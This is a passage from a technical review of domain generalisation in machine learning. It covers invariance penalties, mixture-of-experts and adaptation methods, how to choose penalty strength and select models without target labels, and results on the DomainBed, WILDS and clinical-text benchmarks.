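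| Training domains | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, penalty weight 1 | 50.8 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| CORAL, penalty weight 500 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
| MESSI | 50.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 73.5 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, and it falls further with a stronger penalty, which suggests that the constraint is partly responsible. However, the theorem doesn't explain the fall, because an encoder that recognised digits at any angle would satisfy conditional invariance in all 17 domains without losing the information that separates the two classes. With more domains, each also contributes fewer images, which makes the comparisons noisier. No ERM curve shows how much accuracy would have fallen without a penalty.

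### Separate experts for subsets of domains

MESSI replaces a single invariant representation with six experts, which are small networks on top of a shared encoder. A router weights the experts for each image, and the final features are the weighted average of their outputs. The router receives only the image, so the method needs no domain label in a new domain.

The penalty compares an expert's features for one class between two domains, and each comparison has more weight when the router sends that expert many images of the class from both domains. With the paper's settings, the weight ranges from 0.25 to 0.96, so an expert still aligns domains from which it receives few images, at about a quarter of full strength. Other loss terms encourage confident routing, balanced use of the experts and differences between their features.

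The paper tests MESSI on four datasets from DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks for domain generalisation. All the methods in this table use image encoders of the same size. GMoE is an earlier mixture of experts with no alignment penalty. Optimal transport measures how far one set of features would have to move to match another.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
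|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| MESSI with MMD | 89.3 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| MESSI with optimal transport | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

With MMD, MESSI is no better on average than GMoE. The optimal transport version is two points better, but takes about three times as long to train as the MMD version.

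Further tests on PACS keep the architecture fixed. A mixture of experts with no alignment scored 89.1%, and aligning every pair of domains lowered this to 87.1%. Aligning only the pairs chosen by the router, without the terms for confident and balanced routing, gave 89.0%, so selective alignment avoided the harm but brought no benefit. The full method scored 90.9%, and removing alignment lowered this to 86.9%. The alignment and the routing terms seem to help only in combination.

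### Worst-case error and typical error

Disputes about invariance often mix up two aims. One is to minimise the worst error over unlimited shifts. The other is to keep error low over the shifts that actually occur. An example from *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* shows that they can favour different predictors. An outcome Y depends on a recorded cause A and an unrecorded cause B, and a measurement X contains information about B:

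Y = A + B + noise,

X = B − A + noise.

A, B and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor from A alone is A itself, and the best predictor from A and X is (3A + X)/2. X doesn't cause Y, but it improves the prediction because it is a proxy for B. The table gives the squared error of both predictors in new domains that differ from the training data.

| Change in the new domain | A alone | A and X |
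|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 added to X | 2 | 1.75 |
| Noise with standard deviation 2 added to X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 4 added to X | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mean of B rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

If X can become arbitrarily noisy and nothing else changes, using A alone gives the lower worst-case error. If the added noise never has a standard deviation above 1, using X is better even in the worst case. If nine out of ten new domains are unchanged and the tenth adds noise with standard deviation 2, using X lowers the average error from 2 to 1.6 but raises the worst-case error from 2 to 2.5. A proof that a causal predictor is optimal under unlimited shifts is therefore consistent with ERM winning on a benchmark. Anchor regression, covered in the next section, lets a developer choose a compromise between low average error and low worst-case error.

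The last row shows that when B shifts, the predictor that uses only the known cause does much worse, because it has no information about B.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* proposes choosing the variables separately for each new domain. The method trains one predictor for each candidate set of variables on the pooled data, then uses the training domains to learn which set works best for given summaries of the inputs, such as variances and correlations. In the example, noise added to X raises the variance of X but not that of A, and the method should drop X once the difference between the variances exceeds 4. Choosing the set for a new domain requires only unlabelled data from that domain.

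Unlabelled data can't always show which variables to use, though. Suppose the variance of X rises by 4. If the cause is extra noise in X, the errors are 2 for A alone and 2.5 for both variables, so dropping X is better. If the cause is extra variation in B, the errors are 6 and 2.5, so keeping X is better. With Gaussian variables, the joint distribution of A and X is identical in both cases. The paper proves that no summary of the inputs is sufficient for making the choice when this happens. In its two applications, choosing variables separately for each domain worked better than using the same ones throughout, but the gain in predicting census income was small.

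### Stable feature boosting

A developer can also keep an unstable feature but relearn its meaning in each new domain. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, do this with stable feature boosting (SFB), which needs unlabelled data from the new domain. It makes three assumptions:

- The stable features satisfy predictor invariance, including in the new domain.
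- Within each domain, the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. TCRI imposes the same condition, but discards the unstable features after training.
- The stable features help to predict the label in the new domain.

In one of their tests, half the labels are positive and a stable signal agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. An unstable signal agrees 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. SFB adapts to the test domain as follows:

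1. It creates pseudo-labels from the stable signal. An example whose stable signal is positive gets a positive pseudo-label with probability 75%.
2. It estimates the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from the stable predictor's own probabilities. Here it is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% in each class.
3. It learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable signal. When that signal is positive, 40% of the pseudo-labels are positive.
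4. It corrects for the errors in the pseudo-labels. The probability of a positive label is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/(0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 10%, which is exactly right.
5. It adds the log-odds from the two signals and subtracts the log-odds of a positive label overall.

The model has now learned, without labels, that the unstable signal is reversed. In the test domain, ERM was 9.9% accurate, IRM 74.9% and SFB 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. Eastwood and colleagues prove that SFB reaches the best possible predictor from the two sets of features if it has enough unlabelled data and its unstable classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels. The stable predictor need only be slightly better than chance, although a weaker one requires more data.

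The correction can fail badly if the features aren't independent given the label. For example, if the unstable signal is a copy of the stable one, 75% of the pseudo-labels are positive when the signal is positive. Step 4 then gives a probability of 1.5, which the algorithm cuts to 1, so the model assigns probability 1 to predictions that are right only 75% of the time. A milder violation did little harm in another synthetic test, where SFB scored 88.6%.

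A change in label frequencies can break the first assumption. In the summer clinic from the flu example, 50% of patients who test positive have flu, as do about 1% of those who test negative. In the winter clinic, half the tests are positive and 50% of patients have flu. A model that applies the summer probabilities there gives flu pseudo-labels to about 26% of patients, and more unlabelled data won't correct this.

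SFB also inherits the difficulties of finding stable features, since its experiments use an IRM penalty to find them. It needs calibrated probabilities too, meaning that predictions made with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. On PACS, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points, depending on the unseen domain. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from WILDS, all the methods performed about equally well once tuned.

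### Weighting source domains by style

SFB still needs one relation between features and label that holds in every domain. LADDER, introduced in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), allows that relation to vary. It first trains one encoder for content, which should predict the label, and another for style, which should identify the domain. It then freezes both encoders and trains a separate classifier for each source domain on that domain's content features.

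When the model reaches a new domain, LADDER compares the style features of a set of unlabelled images with those stored for each source domain. It selects the K closest sources and weights each in proportion to exp(−distance/τ), where τ controls how strongly the closest ones dominate. The prediction is the weighted average of their classifiers' outputs before conversion to probabilities. The classifiers themselves do not take style features as input. For example, predictions for a camera in a cloudy forest would come mainly from the classifiers for similar forests.

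LADDER assumes that domains with similar styles have similar relations between content and label. This could easily fail in medicine, where two clinics with identical cameras may treat very different populations. The source domains must also cover the range of styles in new domains. In the bound, the term for gaps in coverage is proportional to (K/E)^(1/d), where E here is the number of source domains and d is the dimension of the space of styles. With d = 5 and K fixed, halving this term requires 32 times as many source domains.

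The experiments support using separate classifiers more consistently than they support using style. On satellite images of land use, with years as the domains, ERM scored 46.7% and LADDER scored 50.2%. But giving every source equal weight scored 49.7%, so style accounted for only about half a point of the gain.

Style mattered much more on wildlife-camera images, where accuracy was 44.4% with equal weights and 61.7% with LADDER. The best competing method, ARM-CML, which adapts its predictions to the average features of unlabelled images, scored 54.1%. However, ARM-CML had a higher macro F1 than LADDER, at 14.7% compared with 11.6%. Macro F1 combines missed detections and false alarms and counts every species equally, so LADDER's advantage in accuracy probably comes mainly from common species.

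In LADDER, Jiang and colleagues still enforce some invariance by training the content encoder with an adversarial penalty that suppresses domain information, as in DANN. If species frequencies differ between cameras, this penalty can also remove information about the species.

### When strict invariance is worth its cost

Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that average accuracy can hide the failures that matter most, and give self-driving cars and healthcare as examples. Suppose ten clinics each have 100 patients. A model using an unstable signal is right for 95% of patients in nine clinics and 10% in the tenth, while a model using only a stable signal is right for 75% everywhere. The first model makes 135 errors and the second makes 250, but 90 of the first model's errors are among the 100 patients in the tenth clinic.

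If all errors are equally harmful, the first model is better. The second can be better if a collapse at one clinic would do disproportionate harm, for instance because doctors there trust the model and can't quickly tell that it has failed. The case for the second model is even stronger if someone can manipulate the unstable signal, because past data is then a poor guide to how large the shift could become.

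Adaptation doesn't remove the need for this choice. SFB and LADDER both need unlabelled examples from the new domain, which a clinic doesn't have when its first patient arrives. They can also fail if their assumptions are wrong, and without labels the errors would go undetected.

Strict invariance can fail without warning too, if the invariant features leave out a cause that later shifts, as B did above.

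## Choosing the strength of the penalty

A developer trades accuracy against invariance by setting the penalty coefficient λ. With a tiny λ, training produces the ERM model. As λ grows, there may be a useful range where the model drops spurious features and keeps genuine ones. With a large enough λ, the model often collapses and gives the same output for every input.

### From no effect to collapse

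A constant output has a penalty of zero, so it beats a useful model on the training objective once

λ > (loss of the constant output − loss of the useful model) / penalty of the useful model.

With two equally common classes, a constant output has a cross-entropy of 0.69 and a penalty of zero. If a useful model has a cross-entropy of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.05, training favours the constant output once λ exceeds about 6.

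The MNLI models that Veitch and colleagues penalised too heavily collapsed in this way and predicted the same label for every example. The three labels, each with and without a negation word, make six groups. A constant answer is right for two groups and wrong for the other four, so accuracy on the worst group fell to 0.

The threshold is infinite if some useful model satisfies the invariance exactly, but training can collapse even then. In a synthetic test by Chevalley and colleagues, the label Y and the domain E are independent coin tosses. The input has three features, Y, 2Y + 2E and E, each with added noise of variance 1. At λ = 10, a linear classifier predicted the domain from the learned features no better than chance, but accuracy on the label was only 54.2%. Chevalley and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between Y and E, but their equations make the two independent.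 Subtracting twice the third feature from the second removes E, and combining the result with the first feature predicts the label with about 75% accuracy.

Bias in the MMD estimate may be responsible. Their formula includes each example's similarity to itself, so with an average similarity of 0.5 and batches of 64 split into two mixtures, the estimate averages at least 0.03 even if the mixtures have identical distributions. At λ = 10 this adds 0.3 to the objective. A constant output avoids this increase, which is larger than the reduction of about 0.18 in cross-entropy that the best invariant features achieve.

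A stronger penalty can even produce less invariance. On German credit records, with gender treated as the domain, Chevalley and colleagues got the highest accuracy on credit risk at λ = 1, where a classifier trained to recover gender from the features also did worst. Higher values of λ made gender easier to recover, which they interpret as over-regularisation. The cause may be the feature shrinking described earlier, which a newly trained classifier can undo with larger weights.

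### Why λ doesn't transfer between set-ups

The same λ can be far too strong in one set-up and have no effect in another, because the size of the penalty depends on several other choices.

The effect of a given λ depends partly on the kernel. In the earlier example with four points, widening the kernel from 1 to 10 cut the squared MMD from 1.16 to 0.039, so λ would have to be about 30 times larger to give the penalty the same weight. The code that Chevalley and colleagues print adds up seven Gaussian kernels without dividing by seven, so its squared MMD can reach 14, compared with at most 2 for a single Gaussian kernel.

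The right λ also depends on the scale of the features. Veitch and colleagues apply the penalty to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with a kernel width of 10, so two predictions 2 units apart have a similarity of 0.98. If every prediction in one group were 2 units from every prediction in the other, the squared MMD would be only 0.04. Such small values may be why their search went as high as λ = 128. Other penalties can be even more sensitive to scale. With squared error, measuring the label in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the loss by 10,000 and IRMv1's penalty by 100 million.

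Batch size changes the bias. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced the DomainBed benchmarks, whose hyperparameter search uses batches of 8 to 45 images per domain. With the biased estimate, the same λ therefore creates more than five times as much pressure to make all features alike at the smallest batch size as at the largest.

Programs also differ in how they combine domains. DomainBed averages the MMD over pairs of domains. Five hospitals form ten pairs, so a program that adds up the pairs instead makes the same λ ten times as strong.

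### Schedules and search ranges

Many methods change λ during training. Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues, who introduced DANN, raise the weight of the reversed gradient smoothly according to

λ(p) = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the share of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Early on, the discriminator can't yet identify domains well, so its gradients would mostly add noise to the encoder.

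In IRM, the penalty weight λ usually jumps suddenly instead. *SAND-mask* (2021) explains that a small weight at first lets the model learn predictive features, and a sharp increase then makes the penalty the main part of the objective. In the code for the original Colored MNIST experiment, λ is 1 for the first 190 steps and about 91,000 for the remaining 311. After the jump, the code also divides the whole objective by λ to keep the gradients manageable, which leaves the prediction loss with a weight of about 1/91,000. The result therefore depends heavily on what the model has learned by step 190 and on when training stops.

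DomainBed searches these ranges, drawing values evenly on a logarithmic scale:

| Method | Setting | Default | Search range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | λ | 1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| DANN and conditional DANN | λ | 1 | 0.01 to 100 |
| IRM | λ | 100 | 0.1 to 100,000 |
| IRM | warm-up steps | 500 | 1 to 10,000 |
| REx | λ | 10 | 0.1 to 100,000 |
| REx | warm-up steps | 500 | 1 to 10,000 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz try 20 random settings for each method and test domain. For IRM, that gives about three values of λ per factor of ten, each with a different warm-up, learning rate and batch size. DomainBed trains for 5,000 steps by default, so in about one run in 13 the warm-up is set to last longer than training, and the penalty never reaches full strength.

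The range for MMD has the opposite problem, because it never gets close to zero. This may be why pairwise MMD did so much worse than ERM on DomainNet. Choosing the settings with test-domain labels raised its accuracy only from 23.4% to 23.5%, so the problem wasn't the choice among the 20 settings. The standard error over three repetitions was more than nine points, which suggests that training worked in some repetitions and failed in others. A range that included much smaller values should have let the method behave much like ERM.

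### When the loss and the penalty conflict

Warm-ups are partly a response to conflicting gradients. Suppose that, for two of the model's weights, the gradient of the loss is (1, 0) and that of the penalty is (−3, 4). With λ = 1, gradient descent moves against their sum, (−2, 4), which lowers the penalty but raises the loss. A small step lowers both only if λ is between 0.12 and 0.33, and this range changes during training.

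Training with a fixed λ can also miss good compromises between loss and penalty. Suppose three models have losses of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60 and penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0. The first model has the lowest total (loss plus λ times penalty) when λ is below 0.4, and the third does when λ is above 0.4. No value of λ selects the second, so a search over λ can jump from a model barely affected by the penalty to one that has collapsed.

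Pareto methods treat the loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no change can improve one objective without worsening the other. Multiple-gradient descent, a standard method of this kind, recomputes the weights on the two gradients at every step, choosing the weighted average with the shortest length. In the example, this is 7/8 of the loss gradient plus 1/8 of the penalty gradient, or (0.5, 0.5). A small step in the opposite direction lowers both objectives at the same rate.

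The ERM model is already Pareto optimal if any change to it would raise the loss, so a developer still has to choose a compromise. Pareto invariant risk minimisation, which Yongqiang Chen and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a Pareto-optimal model that matches a stated preference between the objectives. The developer sets this preference as a number, instead of choosing λ. The method also adds REx's penalty to IRMv1's, which helps exclude false solutions like the one Kamath and colleagues found. If the penalty doesn't fit the causal structure, better optimisation will only make the model satisfy the wrong constraint more closely.

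### Anchor regression: a coefficient with a meaning

In anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, the coefficient has a precise interpretation. The method fits a linear model using an "anchor", a variable such as the domain that influences the data from outside. It splits the squared error into two parts. The between-domain error is the average, over domains, of the squared mean residual. The within-domain error is what remains after subtracting each domain's mean residual. Anchor regression then minimises

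within-domain error + γ × between-domain error.

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. For larger γ, the objective equals the worst expected squared error over shifts that act in the same directions as the differences between the training domains and are up to √γ times as large. This result assumes a linear system in which each shift adds something to the variables without changing how they affect one another.

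Suppose predictor 1 has a within-domain error of 1 and a between-domain error of 0.5, while predictor 2 has errors of 2 and 0. Their objectives are 1 + 0.5γ and 2, so predictor 2 has the lower objective only if γ exceeds 2. With two equally large training hospitals, a between-domain error of 0.5 means that predictor 1 is on average 0.71 too high in one hospital and 0.71 too low in the other. In a new hospital that differs twice as much, predictor 1 would be off by 1.41 on average, and its squared error would be 1 + 1.41² ≈ 3, while predictor 2's would still be 2.

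The earlier example with a cause A, an unrecorded cause B and a proxy X shows how the predictor changes with γ. Suppose one training domain raises the mean of X by 1 and a second domain of the same size lowers it by 1. Anchor regression then gives X a weight of 1/(2 + γ). The table shows the squared error in new domains that shift the mean of X by different amounts.

| γ | Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
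|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.33 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.94 |
| No limit (A alone) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The best γ for a given shift is the square of the ratio between its size and the size of the shifts in training. A developer who expects new clinics to differ up to twice as much as the existing ones do can therefore choose γ = 4 without any data from the new clinics. But this protects only against the kinds of shift that occurred in training. If B shifts in a new domain but did not shift in training, a large γ can make the errors worse.

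No comparable theorem links the λ of an MMD or IRMv1 penalty in a neural network to the size of a shift, so developers have to choose λ by trying several values and comparing the results.

### Selecting a model without target labels

The usual way to choose the penalty weight λ is to hold out some data from each training domain and pick the model with the highest accuracy on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this training-domain validation. It favours a small λ whenever the spurious feature helps in the training domains, as colour does on Colored MNIST.

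Choosing λ by the training objective doesn't help either. The penalty is never negative, so the lowest achievable value of the objective can't fall as λ increases, and λ = 0 always looks best. Choosing λ by the penalty alone favours a constant output.

Leave-one-domain-out validation comes closer to the real task. For each setting, the developer holds out each training domain in turn, trains a model on the others, and tests it on the held-out domain. The developer then picks the setting with the best average accuracy and uses it to train a final model on all the domains. With five hospitals and 20 settings, this means training 100 models before the final one. The method assumes that new domains will differ from the training domains in the same way that the training domains differ from one another.

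In "oracle" selection, the developer chooses the settings using labels from the test domain. This shows what a perfect selector might achieve, but it isn't a fair measure of performance in an unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz check only the final model for each setting, so the developer can't also use the test labels to choose when to stop training. The table gives the accuracies they report, in per cent, on Colored MNIST, averaged over its three domains, and on all seven DomainBed datasets.

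| Selection method | Colored MNIST: ERM | IRM | MMD | All seven: ERM | IRM | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Test-domain labels | 57.8 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy is 9.9 points higher than ERM's when developers select models using test labels, and 0.5 points higher when they use training-domain validation. In the domain with reversed colours, models selected by training-domain validation reach 10.2% with IRM and 10.0% with ERM. IRM can produce a much better model here, but training-domain validation doesn't select it. Averaged over all seven datasets, though, IRM is less accurate than ERM under every selection method, so poor selection can't be its only problem.

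Leave-one-domain-out validation does badly on Colored MNIST partly because there are only two training domains. Holding one out leaves a single domain, so there is no pair for a pairwise MMD penalty to compare, and λ has no effect during the search. Even with three or four training domains, the developer tunes λ on fewer domains than the final model is trained on.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also ask researchers to state clearly any use of test labels. A small labelled sample from the target gives noisy comparisons between settings. With 100 examples, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about four points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of test examples and found the variance too high.

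### Validation under simulated shifts

If the developer has recorded the nuisance factor or the source, they can use held-out data to simulate the shift. On Colored MNIST, resampling the validation set until colour is unrelated to the label lowers the colour model's accuracy from 85% to 50%. The shape model's accuracy stays at 75%, so the developer would choose that model.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* automates such tests for text classifiers. In its experiments, positive labels are about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the shifted test reverses this ratio. The researchers tried 16 random settings per method, chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, and then repeated training with five random seeds. For ERM, worst-group accuracy on data like the training data was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy after the shift. ERM still did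 poorly after the shift even when the researchers used labelled data from the shifted test to choose when to stop training.

For a fixed model, though, performance changed predictably with the strength of the shift. The researchers varied the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of positive labels. A linear function of this quantity explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three datasets with real differences in source. A developer can therefore measure performance under a few simulated shifts and estimate it under others, as long as the deployed model faces the same kind of shift. The toolkit handles only two sources and two labels. The researchers recommend simulating shifts in both directions, because performance can depend on the direction.

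### Estimating target error from disagreement

In domain adaptation, the developer can also use unlabelled target data. Chuang and colleagues estimate a candidate model's target error using "check models", which are domain-invariant classifiers with low source error and well-aligned features. They adjust a check model to disagree with the candidate on as many target examples as possible, while keeping the check model's own loss and penalty low. The estimate is the share of target examples on which the two models disagree. It differs from the true error by at most the highest target error of any check model that meets these conditions.

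They compared this with two alternatives. The first is the source error plus the drop in the model's average confidence from source to target. The second is the source error plus the discrepancy from the Ben-David bound. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Check models | Confidence | Ben-David bound |
|---|---|---|---|
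| ERM, digits | 7.3 | 40.6 | 45.0 |
| ERM, office objects | 3.4 | 10.6 | 28.1 |
| DANN, digits | 4.3 | 24.2 | 12.4 |
| DANN, office objects | 2.1 | 8.8 | 11.4 |

The confidence method mostly underestimated the error, because models often assign high confidence to wrong predictions. The estimates from check models followed the true target error closely enough to be useful for choosing which layer to align and when to stop training. Chuang and colleagues didn't test them for choosing λ.

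The method also depends on alignment working. In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, a candidate that uses the correct map will disagree on every target example with a check model that uses the reversed one. Its estimated error is 100%, although its true error is zero. This disagreement can't help the developer choose between the two maps, but it shows that the available data allows opposite answers.

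### A practical procedure

1. Before tuning λ, fix the choices that change the size of the penalty: the feature scale, the rule for the kernel width, the batch size and whether to average over pairs of domains. Use the unbiased MMD estimate if batches are small.
2. Set aside one whole domain for the final test, if there are enough, and don't use it for any choice.
3. Train an ERM model and measure its loss and penalty on held-out data. Subtract its loss from that of a constant output and divide by its penalty. With losses of 0.69 and 0.30 and a penalty of 0.08, this gives about 5. Search from a thousandth of this value to ten times it, multiplying λ by about three each time, and include λ = 0. If the penalty's units change, this range changes with them.
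4. Introduce the penalty gradually or after a warm-up, and check that the warm-up ends well before training does.
5. For each λ, record accuracy by domain and class and the share of predictions in each class. Freeze the features and train a new classifier to identify the domain, within each class if the penalty is conditional. (For predictor invariance, compare the label rates for similar predictions across domains instead.) Reject models that have collapsed, and those in which a larger λ lowered the penalty but not the new classifier's accuracy.
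6. Choose among the rest with the best evidence available. If the nuisance factor is on record, use validation data with simulated shifts. Otherwise, with at least four training domains, use leave-one-domain-out and look at the worst domain as well as the average. With unlabelled target data, use disagreement between models as an additional warning.
7. Repeat the best few settings with several random seeds. If two values of λ perform equally well within the noise, take the smaller one. If λ = 0 is among them, use ERM.
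8. Test the chosen model and ERM once on the domain set aside in step 2, and report how the selection worked along with the result.

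## What benchmarks and field data show

Before 2020, researchers usually tested new domain generalisation methods with their own choice of datasets, network and tuning rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that these differences made published comparisons unreliable, and noted that some papers didn't explain how the settings were chosen. In DomainBed, they tuned fourteen methods in the same way on seven image datasets.

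### DomainBed

Two of the datasets contain coloured or rotated digits. The other five contain photographs and drawings, and for these every method started from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large photo collection. Each domain served in turn as the unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times, with new random settings each time, and trained 58,000 models in total.

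The table gives accuracy in per cent on unseen domains, with settings chosen by training-domain validation. The last column also includes the two datasets of digits, on which these methods all scored within half a point of ERM.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
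| DANN | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| Conditional DANN | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| MMD | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

Only CORAL beat ERM's average, by 0.9 points. Most of the larger shortfalls come from DomainNet, and without it every method in the table is within one point of ERM.

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. This doesn't quite fit their statement that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of their three selection rules. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method, since using ResNet-50 instead of the smaller ResNet-18 raised ERM's average by 3.8 points.

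A penalty may tie with ERM because it changed the features without helping, or because the search picked a λ so small that the penalty had almost no effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that most of the methods they tested can behave like ERM under some settings. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that a developer who tunes these penalties without target labels shouldn't expect much from them on similar data, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of strictly enforced invariance.

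"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" questions whether the benchmark datasets are realistic. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few, and nobody knows how accurate a classifier could be without cartoon labels.

### WILDS

Koh and colleagues built WILDS from shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital or a new wildlife camera. They chose datasets on which ERM did much worse after the shift, and tried to check that the shift itself was responsible. For example, a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs might do worse in a new region only because the wheat there grows more densely. They therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included fields from the new regions, and tested both models on the same photographs. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the difficulty of the new regions alone doesn't explain the first model's lower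 score.

The comparison of ERM with CORAL and IRM covers nine of the ten datasets. The penalty coefficients were chosen using separate validation data with a shift similar to the one in the test data, which is more informative than DomainBed's training-domain validation. The table shows the five datasets with the largest differences between methods.

| Task | Measure | ERM without the shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
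|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera images | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 |
| Activity of molecules | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

For toxic comments, the figure without the shift is average accuracy over all comments. IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine datasets, and CORAL did worse on seven. The tumour results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, but IRM's drops in performance on cell images and molecules are too large to be noise.

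Models trained with either penalty did better at detecting toxic comments, but Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to their sampling, which showed the models more examples from rare demographic groups.

WILDS can't show how often real shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which ERM performed well despite the shift. They describe five such datasets, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. WILDS also doesn't separate the possible reasons for a penalty's failure.

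### Features that still vary, and features that lost information

A penalty can fail because the features still differ in the new domain. It can also fail because the features look alike everywhere but no longer separate the classes. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, distinguish these cases by measuring four errors for each trained model:

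1. The model's error in the training domains.
2. The lowest error in the new domains that a final predictor can reach on the model's features, if it learns from labels in those domains.
3. The error in the new domains of the best single predictor for the training and new domains together.
4. The model's actual error in the new domains.

Suppose these errors are 2%, 5%, 12% and 30%. Of the 30 points, 2 were already present in training. Another 3 arise because the features separate the classes less well in the new domains, and 7 because the classes lie in different places in different domains. The remaining 18 come from the final predictor, since a better one exists for the same features.

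Galstyan and colleagues also measure invariance by training a classifier to identify the domain from the features, first with the training domains alone and then with the new domains included.

In one version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour within a domain, and the colours change from one domain to the next. Almost every method, including ERM, produced features that were nearly identical across the training domains but clearly different in new ones. A penalty that compares the training domains therefore had almost nothing to correct. The features still separated the digits, but error in new domains was usually above 80%. The exception was an HSIC penalty with a coefficient near 1, which made the features invariant in the new domains too and reduced error there to 9%, the same as in training. Stronger HSIC penalties made the features collapse.

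Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from WILDS, showed the opposite pattern. The features were about as similar between training and new hospitals as among the training hospitals, but they separated tumours from healthy tissue less well in the new ones. This weaker separation was the largest source of error for models that did well overall. Unequal label frequencies can't explain it, because Camelyon17 has equal frequencies in every hospital by design. Across models, invariance did not correlate with error in the new hospital. Even ERM's features became more invariant as training went on.

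Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on unlabelled ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only the final predictor. The frozen features clearly encoded which hospital an image came from, but ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The improvement at the validation hospital was smaller, from 16.4% to 13.8%. Adding an IRM penalty to the frozen features didn't help, with an error of 8.1% at the test hospital.

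Features can therefore generalise well without being invariant. The experiment doesn't show that invariance harmed the other network, because the two networks also differed in design and pre-training. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

### Clinical and general text in 2026

In May 2026, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* ran the comparison on text, with a shift of known size. The toolkit implements nineteen methods, and its main comparison covers all but backdoor adjustment, which isn't designed for fine-tuning a whole language model. The other eighteen all used BERT, the language model in Veitch and colleagues' experiments.

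Each main dataset has two sources. The first dataset contains clinical notes from two institutions, and the task is to detect drug abuse. The second contains notes from patients admitted by different routes, and the task is to predict whether they died in hospital. The third combines artificial hate speech with posts from a white supremacist forum.

The researchers subsampled each dataset so that half the examples came from each source and half had a positive label. The toolkit set a fourfold difference in label rates between the sources, so about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive in training. The shifted test reversed these rates. A model that learned to recognise the source would therefore do well in training and badly on the shifted test, even though both sources had appeared in training and the overall label frequency stayed the same.

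The table gives accuracy under the reversed rates for the worst-performing combination of source and label, in per cent.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| MMD | 85 | 38 | 51 | 58 |
| CORAL | 85 | 40 | 49 | 58 |
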